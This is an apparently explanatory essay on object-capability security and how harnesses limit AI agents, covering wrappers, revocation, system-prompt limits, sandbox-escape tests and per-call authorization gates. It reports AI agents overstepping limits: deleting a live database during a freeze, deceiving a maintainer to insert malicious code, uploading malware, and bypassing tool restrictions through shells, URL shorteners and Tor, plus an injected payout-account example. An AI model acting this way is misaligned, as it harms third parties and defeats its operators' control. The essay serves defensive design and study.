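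Two further conditions must hold. `folder.read` must return text, because if it returned an open file, `summariser` could write to that file directly. The folder must also reject names that lead out of it, such as `../passwords.txt`, for the same reason that Joe-E leaves out `getParentFile`. So the reviewer has to read the wrapper and the folder's `read` method, but not `summariser`, which the model may write anew each time.

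Permission and authority differ here. `summariser` has permission to use `reader` and no permission on the folder, but it has authority to read every report in the folder. Miller uses a series of sets to describe how permission and authority relate. For a given program, each set in this table contains all the sets above it.

| Set | What it contains | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | What the program can use directly now | Trivial |
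| Eventual permissions | What it will ever be able to use directly | Infeasible, since it depends on how all the programs behave |
| Eventual authority | What it will ever be able to affect, directly or through others | Infeasible, for the same reason |
| Limit from connections and some code | What it could affect if the objects whose code somebody has read behave as written | Feasible |
| Limit from connections alone | What it could affect if every object were hostile | Easy |

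A reviewer wants to know what is in eventual authority, but nobody can compute it. If the payment account is missing from a larger set that contains eventual authority, it is missing from eventual authority too. The two permission sets are smaller than eventual authority, so the account could be missing from both and still be in eventual authority.

A list of the programs with permission to use the folder will include the harness and `reader` but not `summariser`. In 1984, Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving security officers this kind of list for investigating incidents. Miller and Shapiro point out that programmers can make the list misleading just by following good practice and handing out wrappers.

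In a well-known result, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed that under some possible rules for changing permissions, no procedure can always tell whether a program will gain some access. Other sets of rules don't have this problem, and Miller cites proofs for at least three systems. He regards it as a misreading to conclude from the result that such questions have no general answer under any rules.

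A person reading the code can miss a flaw even in a three-line wrapper. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017) presents the first program logic (a set of rules for formal proof) for showing that such wrappers protect an object's private state from unknown code.

### Attenuation, revocation and membranes

`reader` is an example of attenuation, as is a reference to one subfolder obtained from a reference to the whole folder. Writing a wrapper takes effort, so programmers are tempted to hand over the stronger object instead. Mettler and colleagues therefore advise programmers to build weaker versions into the classes they write. Their example is a queue with a method that returns a second object that can only add items. A program that submits jobs gets this second object, so it can't read or remove jobs submitted by others.

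A wrapper can also restrict when access works. David Redell described the method in 1974:

```javascript
function makeRevocable(target) {
  let current = target;
  const forwarder = harden({
    read(name) {
      if (current === null) throw new Error("access withdrawn");
      return current.read(name);
    }
  });
  const revoke = harden(() => { current = null; });
  return { forwarder, revoke };
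}
```

The harness gives `forwarder` to `summariser` and keeps `revoke`. The forwarder works exactly like `reader` until the harness calls `revoke`, after which it produces an error. If `summariser` has passed the forwarder to a helper program, the helper loses access at the same moment, because `summariser` had only the forwarder to pass on.

Revoking a forwarder doesn't cut off other capabilities that its target has already handed out. Suppose the harness wraps an object whose `open` method returns a live connection to a file, and `summariser` calls `open` while it has access and keeps the connection. Calling `revoke` then disables the forwarder but not the connection, because `summariser` uses the connection without going through the forwarder.

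A *membrane* solves this by putting a forwarder round each capability in the messages and replies that pass through it. These new forwarders wrap the capabilities that pass through them in the same way, and a single switch turns all of them off. The wrapping works in both directions, so if `summariser` sends the folder an object, the folder receives it wrapped. Two objects on opposite sides therefore can't connect directly, even if both try to. Text and numbers pass through unwrapped because revoking access can't erase what a program has already read. Miller describes the simple version of the membrane as secure but not yet efficient enough for practical use.

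Programs can combine these wrappers without planning ahead. `summariser` can wrap the forwarder it received in its own revocable forwarder, then pass that to a helper it doesn't trust. Each party relies on its own wrapper and needn't know about the other's. A faulty wrapper does limited damage because it can leak only the references it holds. If programmers had to add each new policy to the operating system, a mistake in any one policy could affect everyone using the system.

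### Two old objections

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, disputes the beliefs, held by many security researchers for decades, that capability systems can't take access back and can't keep it from spreading. It also disputes the belief that capabilities are only another way to write down an *access control list*, the list of who may use a file. The two seem to record the same facts because both can be read from a table with a row for each program and a column for each file. An access control list is one column, and a program's capabilities are one row.

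Miller and colleagues answer that the table is a snapshot and leaves out how access changes. It also omits a practical difference. A list attached to a file has to name the programs that may use it, but programs start and stop all the time, so real systems name user accounts instead. Solitaire therefore runs with all of its user's access. A program that works with lists also needs a separate way to identify a file, and this separation of naming from permission makes the confused deputy possible.

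The objection that capabilities cannot be revoked is partly true. Once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the resource. Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell concluded in 2001 that revocation was infeasible. Miller and colleagues reply that access can be revoked with Redell's forwarder, which passes the program's requests to the resource until someone disables it. The program then still holds its capability to the forwarder, but the capability no longer does anything. KeyKOS and EROS, two capability operating systems, use a cache to keep the forwarding step from slowing every access.

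This reply works only if whoever grants access plans for revocation in advance. If the harness gives `summariser` a direct reference to the folder, it can't revoke that access later. With an access control list, an owner can revoke access by deleting an entry, even without having planned for it.

The objection about spreading access is based on an attack that Earl Boebert described in 1984. In it, a system has two levels, secret and public. A public program may write to public memory, and a secret program may read public memory but must not write to it. The public program stores its write capability for public memory in that same memory. The secret program reads the capability and can then use it to copy secrets into public memory, where anyone can see them.

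The attack works only if programs can store and read capabilities like any other data. Most capability systems separate capabilities from data, so permission to read data from a piece of memory doesn't include permission to take capabilities out of it. Boebert's argument holds for systems in which a capability is just a secret string of bits, although some designers have found ways to prevent the attack there too. The access tokens that many online services issue to programs are strings of this kind, and anyone who can read one can use it.

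Dan Wallach and colleagues objected in 1997 that two programs that can exchange references can share their capabilities without the system's involvement. Miller and colleagues agree, but point out that the system can deny the two programs references to each other. They blame the misunderstanding on the popular comparison of capabilities with keys. People can give a copy of a key to anyone they meet, but in an object-capability system one program can pass a reference to another only if a reference already connects them.

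Miller and Shapiro describe how to confine a program from a supplier the customer doesn't trust. Max sells a calculator program, and Cassie wants to use it on her accounts without the figures getting back to Max. If Max offered a calculator that was already running, Cassie couldn't know what else it was connected to. So Max hands over only the code, which is data and contains no references. Cassie's system creates a calculator from this code and gives it the references she chooses. By the graph argument, the calculator can't reach Max unless something Cassie gave it leads there. A harness is in Cassie's position when it runs a program the model has just written.

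Not everyone found the replies convincing. On a cryptography mailing list, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter, who thought it was cheating a bit for the paper to answer complaints about capabilities by extending the model. Gutmann (2015) suggested on the same list that anyone can demolish myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that don't have to work in practice.

Leichter's complaint doesn't apply well to revocation, because a forwarder is an ordinary object and Dennis and Van Horn's design already let a running program offer part of itself to others as a new capability. His complaint is stronger on confinement, where the reply depends on the rule that an introducer must have a reference to the receiver. Not all the early systems had that rule. *Capability Myths Demolished* includes the early operating system CAL-TSS among those that satisfy it. Three years later, Miller named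 the same system as an exception in his dissertation, and added that capabilities can't solve the confinement problem without the rule. The old objections were therefore right about only some capability systems.

Gutmann's doubt is about practice, for which there is less evidence. Karger, one of the critics, acknowledged in 1988 that KeyKOS achieved confinement, and MetaMask's use of Hardened JavaScript shows that a company can build a product on these ideas. However, neither fact shows how often such systems have stopped a real attack.

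### What the model leaves out

Miller's analysis covers only messages that travel along references. He says it excludes *covert channels*, which are ways to communicate through something not meant for it. For example, a program could send a secret to another program, one bit at a time, by keeping the processor busy or idle while the other measures how long its own work takes. The graph doesn't show this channel because no reference connects the two programs.

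Designers can make it harder for one program to detect what another is doing by removing its means of measurement. In Hardened JavaScript, code in a new compartment can't read the time. It also can't use JavaScript's random number generator, because a program that draws from a shared generator can detect when another program has drawn from it. Many useful programs need a clock, though, and the project's overview says that the host can safely supply one if the process contains code from only one party and no confidential information.

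References also don't limit how much of a shared resource a program uses. Joe-E puts no limit on computation or memory. In Hardened JavaScript, an endless loop in one compartment can stop all the others in the same process, so the overview recommends combining compartments with separate processes, which an operating system can interrupt.

Enforcement depends on the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the limits to hold. For Joe-E, these include the Java virtual machine, the compiler, the tamed library and the verifier. The verifier has to account even for code that the compiler inserts without the programmer seeing it, and Mettler and colleagues wrote more than 300 tests for it. For Hardened JavaScript, the trusted computing base includes the JavaScript engine and any tool that packages the program for release, because an attacker who controls that tool can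 alter the protection before it runs. The documentation therefore advises developers to load the protective library separately. Other systems enforce references at a lower level, in an operating-system kernel such as seL4 or a processor such as CHERI, where there is less software to trust.

Computers that don't trust each other have no common system to enforce the rules. E and Endo can extend references across a network by sending very large, unguessable random numbers over encrypted connections. Miller accepts that these secret strings give weaker guarantees. One machine can decide which references to send to another, but it can't verify how the other machine creates its objects or what those objects are connected to. A harness that uses a tool on another company's server is in the same position as Cassie when Max offers her a calculator that is already running.

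## How far written instructions limit an AI agent

An object-capability system keeps a program away from the payment account by giving it no reference to the account. Most people who deploy an agent instead put the limit in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request, and leave the agent with all the access it had before. This limit is a convention, like Python's underscore, but a model can disregard an instruction in ways that a program can't disregard an underscore.

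### Underscores and instructions

Nothing enforces a leading underscore in code or a written instruction, so each works only if its reader (a programmer or a model) follows it.

A program accesses a name marked private with a leading underscore only if somebody wrote code that does so. A reviewer can look for that code in the source before the program runs. The programmer also had to type the underscore, so they probably knew they were ignoring the convention.

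A reviewer who reads the system prompt and the harness in advance can't find the tool call that will break an instruction, because the model generates its calls as it works. The same prompt may also lead to a different call next time. The model may break an instruction because it misinterprets what the instruction covers, because an attacker has inserted text that redirects it (prompt injection), or because the forbidden route is the one that works on a hard task.

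An agent also has to interpret written instructions. It can easily tell whether a name starts with an underscore, but "make no changes this week" leaves it unclear whether the agent may restart a server or empty a temporary table.

Written instructions have an advantage over Python's underscore convention. Python does nothing to enforce the underscore that marks a name as private, but AI companies train their models to follow instructions, so a model may decline to make a call that nothing would have blocked. Researchers can measure how often it declines.

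### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from requests in ordinary language. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) quotes his instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

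The public evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's messages. In one message the agent gave panic as its reason, but this is weak evidence about the cause because a model generates explanations of its behavior the same way as any other text. Lemkin also seems to have believed a message that the deletion was irreversible, although The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. We therefore can't tell whether the model misunderstood the freeze, lost track of it or disregarded it to get something done.

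The deletion was possible because the agent had working access to the live database and the freeze existed only as a request. Lemkin had already complained that the agent kept ignoring code freezes. According to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Replit's fixes included separating databases. An agent that works on a development copy and has no login to the live database can't delete the live data, whether or not it understands what a freeze is.

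### Limits that nobody wrote down

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a more serious incident a year later. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent attempts a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations.

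| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent posted public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only the vigilance of the people involved had prevented it.

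These agents didn't break a written rule, because AISI hadn't told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI explains that with earlier models, the need for such instructions hadn't been clear. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, but agents in some other runs had what they needed and still went beyond the task.

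So the incident can't show how well models obey instructions, but it does show that the people who write instructions have to anticipate each act they want to forbid. A guard with a list of forbidden files has the same problem. Better models may make it worse. Anthropic observes that its stronger models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

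Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the AISI case an authority failure, because the agents could do more than their operators meant to allow. No agent broke out of AISI's test environment. He contrasts this with an incident at OpenAI, where models in research evaluations defeated the controls meant to isolate them. AISI has since decided to add detailed network controls to its cyber ranges and to require a justification for each grant of internet access.

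Instructions can also describe a limit that does not exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases from security tests that an outside partner had built. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, and Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

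According to Anthropic, Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. In the case that most concerned the company, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most people install Python software. Falsely telling a model that a system is isolated does more damage than a false comment in a program. The computer ignores comments, but the model takes the description into account and may be less careful as a result.

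### Is a shell like reflection?

A general shell can get around the limits on an agent's other tools, much as reflection gets around Java's `private`. Suppose the harness in the office job restricts `read_file` to the reports folder but also provides a shell:

```
read_file("../passwords.txt")    # refused: outside the reports folder
shell("cat ../passwords.txt")    # works if the account may read the file
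```

The check on `read_file` works correctly, but the second call doesn't go through it. Like reflection, the shell has legitimate uses, and a coding agent needs it to run tests and install libraries. But it also makes the list of tools a poor guide to the agent's authority, as the list of visible names was in pysandbox.

The analogy is limited because `setAccessible` turns off a check that Java would otherwise make, whereas `cat` uses access that the account already has, and the operating system still checks that access. If the password file belongs to another account or isn't in the environment at all, the shell can't open it either. A shell can therefore bypass written instructions and restrictions on individual tools, much as reflection bypasses Java's access checks, but it doesn't by itself defeat a limit on the whole environment in which it runs.

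Shell use is also harder to recognize in advance. Deep reflection in Java goes through a small set of functions that a reviewer can look for, but a shell can run a script that the model has just written.

Tools other than a shell can also give an agent a way around its limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages, by using services that shorten web addresses. In other cases it worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Address shorteners are harmless public services, and whoever set the fetch tool's limits probably didn't think of them as a way around those limits. Any tool that can reach other services may create a similar gap. During the AISI tests,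 one agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get past some of the restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project.

### Tests in a weakened sandbox

Incidents can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. To measure how common it is, Anthropic placed models in a deliberately insecure *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

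Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) gave a fuller account of this kind of test. Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something outside it that would help the model finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes the design, which has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may ask the model to search for something or stress that the work is urgent, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or authorizes it to use anything outside. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the flawed one, and the models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

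Siren distinguishes between reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is found there, and using it without reasonable grounds for believing this is allowed. Mythos 5 did the last, which is the most serious, in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. These newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The 3.1% figure for Mythos 5.2 falls between these two ranges, probably because it counts every use of outside material, including those for which the model had some justification.

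Siren is the most direct evidence of how much a written instruction achieves, because Anthropic also tested models with the limits written out. It added a description of the sandbox and its access rules, and an instruction to stop and report if the model lacked permission for something. This reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

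This is a large effect for a few lines of text. An underscore has no comparable effect on a program already written to ignore it. The instruction helped fairly reliable models most, which suggests that training and instructions work best together. Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better, but its researchers suspect that training on examples and exercises about respecting boundaries played a part.

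OpenAI has reported a similar improvement. After the incident in which its models defeated their isolation, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Failure rates in the laboratory may be higher or lower than in ordinary work. Most real sandboxes don't have a known hole with something useful just beyond it, so failures may be rarer in practice. But a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a separate audit of Mythos 5.2 in which, by Anthropic's measure, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic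 gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Until somebody measures that, the low rates are good evidence that newer models behave better in tests, but weaker evidence about how they behave elsewhere.

### Resistance to persuasion

In Siren, the temptation comes from the task itself, whereas in prompt injection it comes from an attacker, who can revise the text when it fails. Attackers who adapted to a defense and kept trying used to have the advantage. As recently as early 2026, VentureBeat reported that persistent attackers got past the defenses of Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time.

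Models have become harder to persuade since then. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from August 2026. When an automated attacker called GPT-Red posed as the user and tried to override higher-priority instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time. When the malicious text was in material the model received through a tool, such as an email or a web page, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The rates for two related models, Terra and Luna, were slightly lower, at 3.32% and 2.94%. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Both companies have released newer models since.

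The higher OpenAI figures are relevant to the office job because an attacker who hides a line in a quarterly report isn't posing as the user, and the agent has to read the report to summarize it. These percentages are averages over attempts in OpenAI's test environments. They don't give the probability that an attacker will break into a particular company, which also depends on how often attackers try, how good their text is and what the agent can reach if it follows the text.

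### What only an instruction can express

The best argument for instructions, regardless of their failure rate, is that some limits can't be written as access rules. Suppose an office asks an agent to delete only the obsolete files in a shared folder. An access rule can limit deletion to that folder and to files that nobody has opened for two years. But a signed lease may still matter after ten years unopened, and a draft can become obsolete an hour after somebody saves it. The agent has to read the files and know something about the office to tell which are obsolete.

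A model can often identify obsolete files, but a guard that checks only a path and a date can't. The office could instead have a person approve every deletion, but that person would have to make the same judgment, file by file. It could also keep deleted files for a month, which makes mistakes easier to undo but doesn't help anyone decide which files are obsolete.

The access rule prevents the agent from deleting anything outside the folder, and the instruction guides its choices inside it. If the model misjudges a file, the office may lose the lease but not its payroll records.

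Lemkin's freeze was a different sort of limit. "Change nothing in the live database" doesn't require judgment about meaning, and a database can enforce it exactly if the agent's login permits only reading. His instruction to show every change first was enforceable too, since a harness can hold each command until the user approves it. Software could have enforced both limits more reliably than written instructions. The case for relying on instructions is much stronger when no access rule can express the limit.

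### Small failure rates over many runs

A failure rate of 2% sounds low for one task, but companies run agents many times. If each run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* runs go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table applies the formula to three rates from Anthropic's weakened sandboxes. The lowest is Mythos 5's rate of unjustified use when Anthropic combined written rules, a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action.

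| Failure rate per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (Mythos 5.2 uses outside files or credentials) | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 2% (newest models reach outside despite written rules) | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (Mythos 5 with all three measures) | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The table shows how quickly small rates add up. It isn't a forecast for any company, because a company's agents would seldom find a tempting loophole planted in every run.

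With the same three measures in place, the five other models that Anthropic tested had a rate of 0%. But a model that goes through 1,700 independent scenarios without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 0.18%, since a model with that rate would produce that result one time in twenty. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is about 83%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

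The independence assumption is doubtful. An average failure rate of 2% could mean that every run carries a 2% risk, or that a model always fails in 2% of situations and never in the rest. In the second case, a company that repeats a single job a thousand times has a 98% chance of seeing no failures and a 2% chance of seeing a thousand. When runs share causes of failure, the chance of at least one failure is lower than the formula gives, but failures come in clusters. The AISI incident partly fits this pattern, since most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

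An attacker can also make repeated attempts. If each hidden instruction has a 3.77% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. One who learns from each failure should do better. But if a file isn't in the agent's environment, repeated requests for it will keep failing unless somebody made a mistake in building the environment or the agent finds a flaw in it.

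People are also willing to give an agent more access when it fails less often. In a May 2026 article, Anthropic describes risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and credits training and safeguards with steadily reducing the likelihood. The company says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had since become routine. If a company cuts an agent's failure rate to a tenth but gives it access that lets each failure do ten times the damage, and runs it just as often, the expected damage stays the same.

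## Checking each tool call before it runs

A capability is an unforgeable reference, but a model can only write text, which is easy to forge. How can a model hold a capability?

A model can't hold capabilities itself, so the harness has to hold them on its behalf. Operating systems already do this for ordinary programs, and Unix uses something like Dennis and Van Horn's numbered list. When a program opens a file, Unix records the open connection in a table for that program and gives the program only the entry's number, called a *file descriptor*. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, notes that a program can't create a descriptor by guessing its number. The program has to open a file itself, inherit a descriptor from the program that started it, or receive one from another program.

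### A table for each agent

A harness can keep the same kind of table for an agent. For the office job, it might look like this:

```
table for agent 12
  report_1  ->  open connection to q1.txt, read only
  report_2  ->  open connection to q2.txt, read only
  summary   ->  open connection to summary.txt, write only
```

When the model writes `read(report_1)`, the harness finds `report_1` in the agent's table and reads from the connection listed there. `read(passwords)` and `read(../passwords.txt)` both fail, because the harness looks up each name in the table and never treats it as a path. An injected instruction can make the model write any name, but only three names refer to anything, and the agent could already use all three. The harness must identify the calling agent without relying on the model's text, because the model could write another agent's number.

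The names in such a table don't have to be secret, because `report_1` means something else, or nothing, in another agent's table. That isn't true of every identifier a model handles. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting harnesses to servers that provide tools. Since its July 2026 revision, a server that needs to keep information between calls gives out a *handle*, which later calls include as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind this change, has the model carry the handle from call to call.

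If a server accepts a handle from anyone, the handle works like a password. It also sits in the prompt, where an injected instruction could make the model copy it into an email. A reference design described by the Agentic AI Foundation uses 128 random bits for each handle, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, which makes guessing impractical but doesn't prevent copying. A server that also ties each handle to one caller in effect keeps a separate table of handles for each agent.

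Many tools still take a path. Here are three ways to let an agent read a report:

```
read_file(path)      # any file the harness can open
read_report(name)    # any file in the reports folder
read(report_1)       # one file, already open
```

With the first, the harness uses its own access to open whatever the model names. With the second, a developer has already bound the tool to the reports folder, using a wrapper like `makeReader`. The model still chooses a name, so the wrapper or the folder has to reject names that lead outside it. With the third, there is no path to check.

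MCP also has a feature called Roots that a harness uses to tell a server which folders to work in. Roots still works, but the July revision schedules it for removal and suggests using tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead. Configuration can bind a tool to a folder in advance, whereas a tool argument may let the model choose the folder.

### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1977 incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy gives what he calls a nearly true account of it in *The Confused Deputy*.

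Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics in a file there called STAT, so the operating system let it write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose BILL. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the output replaced the billing records.

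Hardy explains why checking the file name wouldn't have fixed this. The compiler couldn't refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX either, since some users might have legitimate access there, and a ban on BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then let the compiler choose between its own access and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission opened holes in secure programs, and new restrictions broke programs that had worked.

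In Hardy's remedy, the compiler holds a capability to STAT from the start and uses it to write statistics. The user supplies a capability to the debugging file instead of its name, and the compiler uses that capability to write debugging output. Each capability both identifies a file and grants access to it, so the compiler never combines a name from one party with access from another. A user who has no capability to BILL can't pass it to the compiler as the debugging file.

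A program that holds separate rights can still use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues point out that if it tries each right it holds until one works, it may use the wrong party's. To avoid this, it has to remember what each right is for.

### What three agent frameworks check

Many harnesses repeat the compiler's mistake. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined public source code for LangChain and its companion LangGraph, for LlamaIndex, and for the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The first two are general frameworks for building agents, and the third lets agents use the payment company Stripe. The audit, from June, covers what happens between the model's request and the tool's action. (The "capability gates" of the title are limits on which tools an agent has, so the word doesn't mean an object capability there.)

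LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools the agent can use. LangChain turns the model's text into a tool name and arguments, looks up the name in a table and runs the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit has a list of allowed actions and works with keys that the account's owner can restrict. But by default, none of the three checks whether a particular call is allowed with its argument values, which is called *per-call authorization*. Stripe's public code forwards the amount, the customer and other values as the model wrote them.

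The table of tools is already a table of references, and the model can't call a tool that a developer left out. But a single tool can allow too much. For example, `issue_refund` may let the model send any amount to any account. The frameworks can check that an account number has the right format, but this doesn't prevent a refund to an attacker's account, because that number is also correctly formatted.

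Developers can add checks or human approval themselves, so the audit describes defaults and doesn't show that any company's agent is vulnerable. Mellafe Zuvic also didn't examine Stripe's remote server, which may check more than the public code does.

### ScopeGate's rule

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. Its decision rule is short enough to write out:

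```python
def decide(call, context, policy):
    try:
        if call.tool not in policy.tools:
            return DENY("scope")
        rule = policy.tools[call.tool]
        for name, approved in rule.allowed_args:
            if call.args[name] not in approved:
                return DENY("authz")
        if rule.money:
            amount = call.args[rule.amount_field]
            if not (finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= rule.ceiling):
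                return DENY("money")
        if (rule.side_effecting and rule.needs_key
                and not context.idempotency_key):
            return DENY("idempotency")
        return ALLOW
    except Exception:
        return DENY("error")
```

An idempotency key lets a payment system recognize a repeated request, so an agent stuck in a loop doesn't pay the same bill twice.

Suppose a merchant's agent reads a message containing an injected instruction, and the model generates the call `update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")`. The policy lists this tool, but the only approved value for `account` is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so the check blocks the call before the tool runs. When Mellafe Zuvic sent the same call through LangChain's default path to a simulated merchant system, the payout account changed.

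The approved set must come from a source the model can't influence. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy element that derives from a model's output, even if a model wrote it before the job began. This makes the gate hard to manipulate, but also rigid. If the merchant really changes banks, ScopeGate rejects the new account until a person adds it by another route.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks, which used lookalike letters, invisible characters, misspelled tool names and odd amounts. Testing had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") as an amount. NaN makes every comparison false, so the check for amounts above the ceiling did not catch it. The current rule requires the amount to be finite and in range. Mellafe Zuvic then had a model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds, telling it each time why the last call had failed. ScopeGate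 denied all 29 of the model's unauthorized attempts. Of the other 11 calls, 9 were malformed and 2 were harmless.

These results apply only to the attacks tried. The test of legitimate use was even smaller. It had 10 harmless calls, and the gate refused none of them. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still pass that test about one time in eighteen.

### How often models attempt such calls

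A separate test of 27 models measured how often they attempted an unauthorized action that a gate like this would need to block. The injected text presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it at an average rate of 60.3%, and the 15 flagship models at 18.9%. All attempts took place in a sandbox, where they could not cause real harm.

Rates varied widely around the averages. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air attempted the action every time. The flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, though some other flagships had high rates. Wording also mattered a great deal. In a related test, glm-4.7's rate rose from 28.3% with a crude instruction to 100% with text that fitted the task.

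Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the two groups. The related tests of wording used attacks from one author, delivered in one way and in a single exchange. The idea that companies use the cheaper models for high-volume work is inferred from price rather than observed. If it's right, the agents that make the most tool calls also most need a check outside the model.

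### Check the value or remove the choice

ScopeGate lets the agent keep a powerful tool and checks each call the model makes to it. A designer who follows Hardy would instead give the agent a weaker tool. In the payout example, the harness could provide `pay_merchant(amount)`, bound in advance to the merchant's account. Because the tool takes no `account` argument, an attacker would have no account number to change.

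A developer can't fix some arguments before the job starts, such as the text of an email or the amount of a refund, and a company with 300 suppliers won't want a separate payment tool for each one. The harness could instead put one reference per supplier in the agent's table, so that the model writes `pay(supplier_17, amount)`. Checking each account number against an approved set of 300 blocks the same payments.

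Object references and ScopeGate's policy differ when somebody makes a mistake. With object references, if a developer leaves a supplier out of the table, the payment fails, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. ScopeGate also refuses unlisted tools, but it checks only the arguments that have a set of approved values. If whoever writes the policy forgets to list `account`, the model can enter any account number.

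A central policy still has practical advantages. It works with existing tools, and a security team can read it in one place. It can also cover several tools at once, for example with a rule that no agent may hold two particular rights together. A developer who builds narrow tools has to put such a rule into an object that all the tools share.

Neither design helps when the harmful choice is among the permitted ones. An injected line in an invoice might lead the model to pay supplier 17 instead of supplier 18 when both are on the list.

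### Letting a model write the rules

Writing a policy for every job takes effort. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write them. Its rules allow or forbid calls based on the tool and its argument values. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule.

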